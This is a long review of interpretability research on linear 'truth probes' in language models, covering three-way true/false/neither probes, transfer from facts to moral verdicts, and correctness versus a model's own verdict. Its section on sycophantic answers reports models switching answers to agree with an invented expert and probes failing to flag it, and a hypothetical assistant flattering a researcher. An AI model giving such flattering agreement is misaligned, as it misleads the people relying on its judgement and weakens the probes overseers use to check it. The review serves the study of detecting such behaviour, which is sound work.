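The experiment used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of statements, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each set contained plain and negated sentences. To write statements that no model could have learned about, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated new names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that already existed. Of 500 generated city names, 219 remained after a database check and a web search. The resulting statements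 include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

Adding conformal prediction allowed the two-way probes to abstain, by counting any statement without exactly one plausible label as "neither". This mostly failed. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means probe classed 66% of the invented city statements as false, 7% as true and only 27% as neither. On the chat version of the same model, it classed 79% as true and 19% as false. The probe sorted real cities well on both models, so good performance on ordinary statements does not reveal this failure or whether the errors will lean towards true or false. sAwMIL classed 94% to 100% of invented statements as neither across all models and datasets.

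The next table shows how well three of the probes transferred from the dataset they were trained on to the other two datasets. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is chance. The middle column gives results for a simpler three-way probe, a support vector machine that reads only the last token.

| Trained on | Difference of means, two-way | Last token, three-way | sAwMIL |
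|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Word meanings | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The sAwMIL figures here include every statement. They rise to between 0.82 and 0.88 when the probe is allowed to abstain and only the statements it answers are counted.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from having a third class, since the simple three-way probe does nearly as well as sAwMIL. Learning from all the tokens matters when nobody knows where in a text the claim ends. The simple probe's scores fall to between 0.24 and 0.40 when it has to use every token. The comparison with two-way probes is somewhat uneven, because only the three-way probes were trained on data that included invented names.

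### Are true and false opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". If the two were exact opposites, they would lie on one line, and a measure called effective rank would be 1. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL, close to the maximum of 2 for two directions. The researchers conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis.

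This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training method can produce such a result by itself. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). True and false are then perfect opposites along the first axis. The difference of means between the true statements and everything else is (1.5, −1.5), and for the false statements it is (−1.5, −1.5), so the two directions are at right angles. Each probe also has to separate its class from the invented statements, which tilts both directions the same way. A support vector machine would tilt them less, but they would still not be opposites. Other evidence does suggest more than one axis. For example, Poulis and colleagues found reversed rankings on negated sentences in early layers.

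The steering test measured whether adding a direction to the activation just before the end of a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in" changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random ending. At the higher of two strengths, sAwMIL's direction for "true" had a statistically significant effect in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The difference of means had one in 24, although it had been the better steering direction in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on other models. A two-way probe designed by Bürger and colleagues reached 40, so a third class is not necessary for good steering. The test covered only directions for "true", so it does not show whether models use the "neither" signal or the probe merely detects it.

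### What the invented statements show

A model has no information about Staakess, so the experiment shows that probes can detect one kind of ignorance. However, they may do so just by detecting unfamiliar names. Both names in each invented statement are new to the model, while both names in the other statements are real, so a probe could reach nearly 100% this way without representing anything about truth. The six methods compared did not include a classifier trained on the wording alone, a check that Garg applied to other probes.

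Two other studies make familiarity a plausible explanation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and less so whether its answer is true. In LLaMA-3-8B, activations for the subject of the question were about as large for some wrong answers as for correct ones, and smaller for other wrong answers. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) divides "neither" statements into fictional ones, which models have probably read about, and synthetic ones, which are new to them. Treating the synthetic statements as true generally disturbed the models' other beliefs more, so "neither" statements do not behave like a single category. Superficial features of the wording could not fully explain the difference, so familiarity probably involves more than odd spelling.

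Philosophers have also disputed whether a statement about something that does not exist is neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell counted such statements as false, because they imply that the thing exists, while P. F. Strawson thought they were neither. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 65% of the statements about invented cities false and 27% neither, while Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct called 28% false and 71% neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored "false" as an error, but on Russell's view it is the right answer for the sentences without "not".

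Two kinds of statement would help to test whether a probe's "neither" score tracks ignorance or unfamiliar words. "Every kharter is a kharter" is true even though "kharter" is an invented word. "The number of trees on Earth is even" contains only familiar words, but nobody knows whether it is true. A high score for the first and a low score for the second would mean that the probe is tracking unfamiliar words.

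### Four ways to lack a settled truth value

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad introduce "neither" as a label for contested claims, underspecified claims and unknown entities. They acknowledge that using invented names to stand in for ambiguous or context-dependent facts needs further validation. At least four cases could fall under the label, and the experiment covers only part of one.

| Case | Example | What is missing | Statements that would test it |
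|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the model | "The trial cut deceptive answers from 20% to 5%", for a model that never saw the test records | Information that other people have | Obscure facts about familiar things |
| Not yet settled | "The method will halve deceptive answers on the company's next model by the end of 2027" | An event that has not happened | Dated forecasts with outcomes that become known later |
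| Underspecified | "The method works better" | Better than what, and on which models | Pairs with and without the missing detail |
| Not truth-apt | "Let's fund this method" | Nothing, because the sentence makes no claim that could be true | Requests and expressions of attitude with wording close to factual claims |

"This approach is promising" may involve all four. The assistant may not know some of the trial results, and the forecast about stronger models is unsettled. The comparison class is often unstated, and on some philosophical views the rest of the claim expresses an attitude. But if sAwMIL's third class mainly reflects unfamiliarity, the probe would probably classify the sentence as true or false, or abstain, because all the words are familiar. It might be more likely to return "neither" for a proposal with a newly coined name, whatever the proposal's merits.

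Much of the material for a better dataset already exists. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that models should decline to answer, has separate groups for questions with no known answer, subjective questions and questions that lack necessary details. It classes a question as underspecified, rather than as having no known answer, if more detail would make it answerable. Researchers could turn the questions into statements, add the missing details and check whether the probe's output changed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training, which would help with the unsettled cases.

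The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Requests are easy to collect, but a probe could identify them by their grammar without representing whether a sentence can be true or false. Ordinary declarative sentences would make a fairer test, but philosophers disagree about which of them cannot be true or false. Labelling "this is promising" as "neither" would therefore build one side of that dispute into the probe.

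### Studies of gaps other than ignorance

Later work on truth directions, such as *From Directions to Cones* (2025), follows Marks and Tegmark in deliberately excluding such statements. No published study appears to have trained a three-way probe with contested or subjective statements as its "neither" class.

Researchers have studied underspecified questions more directly, mostly in mathematics. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of mathematical questions, each pairing an answerable question with an unanswerable one. The probes read the activations of reasoning models at several points before the final answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes that linear probes can detect answerability in such models but that the evidence comes from a single field. Its own question sets include questions that lack necessary information, questions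 about a passage that lacks it, and questions that nobody can answer. A probe that transferred among all three types would be detecting something more general than unfamiliar names, but it could still be detecting only that the model has no answer to give, rather than that there is no fact.

An older idea separates these two more clearly by defining truth relative to a text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) treats a story as a set of possible situations. A claim is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. If a story mentions a chest without describing its contents, "the chest is empty" is unknown, even though every word is familiar.

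A statement that uses a vague word can be neither true nor false even when no information is missing. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) uses the example "Ethel is short". If we are told that Ethel is a borderline case, we learn that her height is close to the line between short and not short, but we learn nothing about her height if we are told only that nobody knows whether she is short. "Promising" also has borderline cases, and a probe that didn't distinguish them from ignorance would lose the same kind of information.

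*Neither True nor False* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, using seven chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models read a short text in which someone draws five hearts on a card, three of them red and two not, and then judge "The hearts were red". Many linguists hold that when the group is mixed, both this sentence and "The hearts weren't red" are neither true nor false. By contrast, "All the hearts were red" is plainly false and "Not all the hearts were red" is plainly true. The text gives the colours of all five hearts, so ignorance cannot explain a "neither" answer, and the four sentences use almost the same words.

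The same design would work for research claims. A researcher could give a model the full results of five trials, three of which succeeded, and probe "The trials succeeded" alongside "All the trials succeeded". She could then give it everything that Mara and Tom agree on, including the costs and the probabilities, and probe "The approach is promising". A "neither" result could come from the lack of a standard for "promising", but not from missing facts about the trial. She could test that explanation by adding a standard to the text, such as an expected value above zero on Mara's scale.

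A three-way probe might also never return "neither" for evaluative sentences. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* cites a 2025 paper by Lu, Song and Wang, which reports that subjective evaluations and agreement with factual claims share a dimension. If models represent "this is good" and "this is correct" partly along the same direction, a truth probe could give an evaluative sentence a confident score even if the sentence has no truth value.

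## Moral statements and the factual truth direction

Moral statements are the closest to research judgements of all the statements on which researchers have tested truth probes. "This is wrong" evaluates an action much as "this approach is promising" evaluates a proposal, and philosophers disagree about whether either can be true in the way that a statement about a city can. If a probe trained only on factual statements also sorts moral statements correctly, the model must represent something that factual and moral statements have in common. This could be truth, wide acceptance or the model's own agreement with the statement.

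### Transfer between facts and moral verdicts

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of statements.

| Kind | Counts as true | Counts as false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
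| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about giving a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", about the same action |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. For the ethical kind, they took 4,000 short items from the existing ETHICS dataset. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they repeated the key tests on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's statement.

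Within each kind, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. They transferred well between all five kinds, including from facts to moral verdicts and vice versa. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

These results probably overstate how well an arbitrary truth probe would do, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the probe's settings to transfer well among their own kinds of statements. The false claims are also rewritten versions of true ones, some with an added "not", so that word is some evidence of falsehood in four of the five sets. Garg found that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and the same check would be useful here. Wording is less likely to explain the transfer to moral verdicts, because the correct verdict is often "This is not wrong".

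### What counts as ethical truth

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for measuring how well language models predict widespread moral judgements. Ying and colleagues used the part that describes everyday actions in the first person and labels each action as clearly wrong or not. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain provided the labels, and an item stayed in the dataset only if at least four out of five agreed. The dataset excludes ambiguous dilemmas and divisive topics. Annotators in India agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time, so the consensus extends beyond those three countries, at least on cases chosen for being clear.

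In these experiments, a moral verdict counts as "true" if nearly all the annotators would accept it. The probe's success fits both realism and expressivism, because a realist can treat the annotators' agreement as good evidence about what is really wrong, and an expressivist can treat it as a record of shared attitudes.

The way Ying and colleagues presented the items counts against the explanation that the probe detects only approval of the action. The user describes an action, the assistant answers "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the probe uses the activations from that answer. The correct verdict is "This is wrong" for lying to a jury and "This is not wrong" for telling the jury the truth. If good and bad actions each appear with correct and incorrect verdicts equally often, a probe that detected only approval of the action would score at chance, but one that detected the model's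 approval of the verdict could still score well.

Truth probes could also be tracking several other properties. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) shares Marks and Tegmark's concern that they may partly track common belief, because models learn largely by imitating human text. In the ETHICS items, wide acceptance defines the label. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) suggests that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. For example, after a description of perjury, "This is wrong" is a likelier continuation than "This is not wrong."

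The label "not wrong" also only separates clearly wrong actions from the rest, so it applies to making tea as well as saving a life. The closest research equivalent would be a judgment such as "this study is unsound". A study can be sound without being promising, so even a probe that handled "unsound" well might not handle "promising".

### Sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues also tested their probes on what they call sycophantic lying. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to record its own answers. Then they repeated the questions with an introduction from an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. Llama-3.3-70B showed sycophancy in 8.5% of cases. Each case in which the model switched answers is paired with one that has the same question and expert, but in which the expert favours the model's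 original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish them by detecting agreement.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs, barely above chance. A probe trained on the pairs themselves scored above 0.95, so the activations do contain the distinction.

Ying and colleagues interpret the failure as evidence that the model represents sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. But the professor may have persuaded the model, in which case its new answer is not a lie and a probe of its current beliefs should not separate the pairs. Restricting the set to questions on which the model had been confident did not change the results much, but a confident person can also change her mind when an expert disagrees.

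Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to widen the gap. With slightly different settings, probes trained on the four non-moral kinds scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both Llama-70B and Llama-8B before post-training. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

Suppose the research assistant first calls the honest-report method weak, and Mara then mentions her PhD and says she finds the method promising. If the assistant now agrees with her, a probe trained on facts would probably give no warning, whether the assistant was flattering her or had changed its mind.

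The probes also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. In this setting, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe that tracked factual truth would rank the statements backwards and score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which matches neither pattern.

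### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ying and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. For two probes with weights a and b, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the test activations, it is

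similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

In an invented example, two probes have the directions a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −24/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995. The probes differ only in a dimension along which the activations hardly vary, so they rank statements almost identically. Real activations are similarly lopsided. In Llama-3.3-70B, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions.

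The weighted similarity linearly predicted the AUROC of transfer between pairs of datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe sorts those data almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate closely with it will sort them well too. The measure therefore describes transfer but does not explain why it happens. It also cannot predict whether a factual probe will work on research judgements, because calculating it requires a second probe already trained on those judgements.

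The ordinary cosine similarity between probe directions was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some that transferred well, so a right angle between two directions does not show that the probes track different things. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe for what people in a past era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth probe. This is some evidence that truth probes do not simply track whether anyone believes a statement, but the angle alone is weak support for the same reason.

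### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all kinds of statements to those that work on only one. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. Repeating this gave five orthogonal directions that worked across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark in which a model lies about insider trading.

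They then removed these directions, along with others shared by several datasets, and trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the remaining directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the rest. Such a direction might represent a special kind of truth or reflect a quirk of the dataset's wording, which is a real risk when a language model has written most of the statements.

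Another experiment used a technique called LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect truth in one kind of statement. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. If there were only one general direction, erasing it should have damaged all the probes alike. Ying and colleagues estimate that most of the information lies in components shared by three to six datasets, such as one common to ethical, definitional and logical statements.

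The specific directions were better for steering than the general direction. Ying and colleagues added directions to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%. These effects are small and mostly changed the model's confidence without reversing its answers.

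The comparison also favours directions learned from factual datasets, since every test question was factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Without moral questions, the experiment does not show whether the model uses any of these directions when it judges an action.

### The dispute over transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much less transfer. Their models answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained a separate confidence probe for each dataset. The probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between those and biology or mathematics. When they forced the probes to use as few of the numbers in each activation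 as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. A probe trained on six datasets together performed worse on the seventh than a probe trained specifically for it.

The results may disagree partly because judging a given statement differs from judging one's own answer. Most of the false statements in Ying and colleagues' datasets are obviously false to a capable model. Azizian and colleagues' probes had to detect errors in answers the model had just given, and the model may have had no information that those answers were wrong. The assistant's verdict on a proposal is closer to the second case.

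Probes also transfer less well to harder statements, even within one topic. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Judging a research proposal takes many more steps than counting cities, so probes trained on simple factual statements may transfer poorly to it.

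Instructions can also change the truth direction. When the prompt asked whether a simple factual statement was correct, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Adding the instruction sometimes improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without it but scored 0.96 with it. A probe for an assistant's reviews would therefore need testing with the instructions the assistant receives.

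Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer does not rule out a general direction, because a particular probe may miss it. A probe trained on one dataset learns whatever separates the examples in it, which may be a mixture of general and specific directions. A single probe trained on all their datasets, including the sycophantic answers, did about as well as the separate probes.

This reply is correct, but it shows less than it may seem to. Suppose that the average activations of true and false facts differ by (1, 2), and those of honest and sycophantic answers by (2, −1). A difference-of-means probe for facts has w = (1, 2). On the sycophancy cases, it gives a difference of 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so it cannot separate their averages. The average of the two directions, (1.5, 0.5), gives a difference of 2.5 on both datasets. One direction can therefore separate the averages in both, even though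 the original two are perpendicular and might represent unrelated properties.

Azizian and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Their probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe did on its own dataset. They took this as a sign that the separate directions are unrelated, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would also explain why steering with the general directions works badly.

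For research judgements, a probe's performance on kinds of statement missing from its training matters more than its performance after joint training, because joint training requires labelled examples of every kind and contested research judgements have no agreed labels. The transfer from facts to moral verdicts is encouraging because it needed no moral labels, but the failures on sycophancy, biology and mathematics show that such transfer can't be assumed.

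### Probing safe and harmful statements for consistency

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained probes on value-laden statements without labels, using the consistency method of Burns and colleagues. They wrote pairs of "safe" and "harmful" statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In other pairs, the two statements differ only by "not". The probe combines each statement's scores for "Yes" and "No" into an estimate of belief:

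belief = (p(Yes) + 1 − p(No)) / 2

"Belief polarity" concerns which statement in a pair gets the higher score. One of the paper's two new measures, the Contradiction Index, is high when the model appears to accept both statements or reject both:

index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model accepts the safe statement, with scores of 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and rejects the harmful one, with scores of 0.11 and 0.89. The index is 0.17. In another, the model prefers the harmful statement about as strongly, and the index is 0.20. A low index therefore means that the model consistently favours one side, which could be either the safe or the harmful one.

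The training rule cannot identify which end of the direction counts as acceptance either. If the two probabilities for a statement add up to 1, replacing each with 1 minus itself satisfies the rule equally well and reverses every belief. Someone has to choose the end, and with these data the natural way is to use the labels "safe" and "harmful".

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion, the probes separated safe from harmful statements with an accuracy of 0.75 or more in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.322 on average, while the difference between the two ways of writing the pairs was 0.073. The scores thus depend on the meaning of "not" and not merely on the presence of an extra word.

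These experiments cannot separate truth from social acceptability. The statement that women are effective leaders in many fields is true, widely accepted and typical of what developers train assistants to say. A model could favour it for any of these reasons. The same method, applied to "promising" and "not promising", could show whether a model's verdicts are consistent with each other, but it would not detect a model that was consistently wrong about research.

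### From clear moral cases to contested research

Some judgements about research closely resemble the ETHICS items. If a team invented its trial results, almost everyone would accept "This is wrong", and a probe trained on facts would probably score it higher than "This is not wrong". This prediction is an inference from the moral experiments, since Ying and colleagues did not test research cases.

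By contrast, if five researchers like Mara and Tom labelled the verdict on the honest-report method, fewer than four might well agree, and a dataset built by the rules of ETHICS would then leave it out. The same rules remove most cases in which the truth, the majority's opinion and the model's own verdict differ. So even if a probe transfers successfully to the remaining cases, that doesn't show which of the three it would follow on a contested one.

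A probe could rank research claims sensibly and still have the wrong cut-off. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes that separate moral from neutral text, which is an easier task than judging whether an action is wrong. On narrative dilemmas, the probes' directions still placed the moral text above the neutral text in more than 90% of pairs, but the best cut-off had moved. AUROC would not reveal this shift. A factual probe could likewise rank the proposals in a review reasonably but score all of them above 0.5.

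ETHICS also has a separate set of about 1,000 contentious cases, which would allow a better test. Researchers could train a probe on facts, apply it to both verdicts on each contentious case, and compare its scores with the annotators' votes and with the verdict the model gives when asked. If the scores moved towards 0.5 as the annotators became more divided, that would suggest the probe tracks agreement among people, or the model's uncertainty about it. If the scores stayed near 0 or 1 and matched the model's verdict even when most annotators disagreed with it, the probe would more likely be tracking what the model endorses. The same comparison would work for research proposals that several reviewers had voted on independently.

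## Correctness versus the model's own verdict

A capable language model usually accepts true statements on familiar topics and rejects false ones. A probe that separates the true statements from the false ones could therefore be tracking either whether they are true or whether the model accepts them. Lu separated these two properties by collecting cases, on questions with known answers, in which a model misjudged its own answer.

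### Four kinds of answer

In Lu's terms, "objective correctness" is whether an answer matches the answer key, and "self-judgement" is the model's later verdict on whether its answer is right. Together, the two labels sort answers into four groups.

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

In one illustration, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives a 0.86 probability that this is correct, which puts the answer in cell C.

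Correctness and self-judgement agree in cells A and D but disagree in B and C, so only B and C can show which one a probe tracks. A probe that tracks correctness should score B above C, and one that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu filled the cells by having each model answer every question eight times and keeping the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Lu then picked one right and one wrong answer to each question at random and asked the model about each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if, for both answers, the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so its topic and difficulty cannot help a probe tell them apart. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model reads the question about correctness.

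The four models were the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They answered 5,549 maths problems, which take several steps of calculation, and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given film role, which take only recall. The models often misjudged their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong maths answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 correct film answers.

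### Three directions

Lu averaged the activations in each cell and built three directions from the averages, written here as A, B, C and D:

W_mix = A − D

W_meta = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2

W_truth = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2

W_mix is the direction from wrong answers that the model rejects to correct answers that it endorses, so correctness and the model's verdict change together. W_meta, the self-judgement direction, compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. W_truth, the correctness direction, compares correct with wrong answers while holding the verdict fixed. Adding W_meta to W_truth gives exactly W_mix because B and C, the groups where correctness and verdict disagree, cancel.

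Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers endorsed by the model and −2 for rejected ones. The formulas then give W_truth = (2, 0), W_meta = (0, 4) and W_mix = (2, 4).

| Cell | Activation | Score along W_truth | Score along W_meta | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | (1, 2) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
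| B: correct, rejected | (1, −2) | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −2 | −8 | −10 |

W_mix separates correct from wrong answers perfectly when tested only on A and D. But it scores C 12 higher than B, because the verdict moves the activations twice as far as correctness does. If correctness moves them by α and the verdict by β, the gap between C and B along W_mix is 4β² − 4α², which here is 16 − 4 = 12. If correctness moved the activations by 3 instead of 1, the gap would be 16 − 36 = −20, and W_mix would score the correct answers higher.

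### Which direction transfers

Lu also tested an ordinary truth direction, the average of all correct answers minus the average of all wrong ones, which doesn't use the verdicts. Lu fitted it on maths and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight combinations of model and transfer, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. A probe can therefore track the model's own verdict even when its only training labels are "correct" and "wrong".

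The next table gives AUROCs for the self-judgement and correctness directions on cells B and C of the domain they were not fitted on. Each AUROC is for the variable named in the heading and is averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
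| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, though only weakly for Llama-3.1-8B from films to maths. The correctness direction ranked the answers backwards every time. Lu also applied the directions, without refitting them, to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. There, the AUROC was between 0.544 and 0.823 for self-judgement and between 0.206 and 0.487 for correctness. Neither the length of the answers nor the probability the model assigned to their wording explained the difference between maths and films.

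A direction that carried no information about correctness would score about 0.5, so the reversals need an explanation. It follows from Lu's definitions that B − C = W_truth − W_meta. The average gap between B and C along W_truth is therefore

W_truth·W_truth − W_truth·W_meta

and this is negative whenever the two directions overlap enough. An overlap could arise because a yes-or-no verdict is coarse. If a model endorses a correct answer at 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.75, both count as endorsed, and comparing them still picks up a difference in endorsement. Suppose the cell averages are A = (0.5, 3), B = (0.5, −1), C = (−0.5, 1) and D = (−0.5, −3). W_truth is then (1, 2), which gives B a score of −1.5 and C a score of 1.5. Lu's results are consistent with this explanation, since scores along the transferred correctness direction depended more on the model's verdict than on correctness in all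 eight cases.

In this second example, the first number alone still separates correct from wrong answers perfectly. Lu's experiment therefore shows only that differences of averages fail to isolate correctness, and the activations may still contain information about it. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that the difference of means is reliable when other features vary independently of truth, but endorsement does not vary independently of truth. Logistic regression on equal numbers of answers from all four cells might do better, but Lu did not test probes adapted to the task in this way. In one partial exception, Llama-3.1-8B's correctness direction from maths had an AUROC of 0.693 on new maths questions, slightly above the 0.652 of its self-judgement direction, but it fell to 0.222 on films.

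The cases are also unusual because they come from questions that a model answers inconsistently, and they exclude every pair with an unsure verdict. Only 362 of the 5,549 maths questions remained for OLMo-3-7B. Lu does not estimate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters and is far smaller than the strongest current models.

### Why not ask the model?

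Asking a model for its verdict can't always replace a probe, because its stated verdicts can be useless even when its activations are informative. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "YES" to all 1,200. In Lu's table, every valid conclusion would fall in cell A and every invalid one in cell C. A linear probe could not have separated the two by tracking a verdict that never varied, yet it did so with an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument that were absent from its training data.

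Most of this information was available without a probe. Before it outputs a word, the model assigns scores to "YES" and "NO", and the gap between them separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The gap was larger for valid conclusions, but "YES" scored higher even for invalid ones. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the gap shrank to 0.008.

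An assistant that calls every proposal promising might have the same problem. Before training a probe, researchers could compare how strongly the assistant favours "yes" over "no" across proposals. This suggestion is an inference from logic problems, and it would help only if the assistant has worked out something about the proposals' merits. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model where an ant would end up after a list of moves on a grid. When the list was too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the gap 0.54, so there was little for either to detect.

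A model's view of its own progress can also be detected before it gives a verdict. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction from 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. The direction is the average activation after the assistant has satisfied the rule minus the average before. "Value" here means the chance that the current attempt will succeed, which is narrower than whether something is good.

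The researchers then had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 competition maths problems and asked it whether its answers were correct. Activations scored higher along the direction when the model replied "yes". When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, activations scored higher for "no", so the direction does not merely detect the word "yes". Adding the direction to the activations also made the model less likely to stop and change its approach. Both results suggest that the model uses something like a running estimate of its own success, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

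### One direction for opinions and facts

The experiments so far used questions that have correct answers. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) started instead with statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 of these statements, on 40 topics, and had it choose A for support or B for oppose. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9.

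The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, instead of training a probe on these choices. They applied it to 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation. Scores along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices, much more strongly than scores along any other component.

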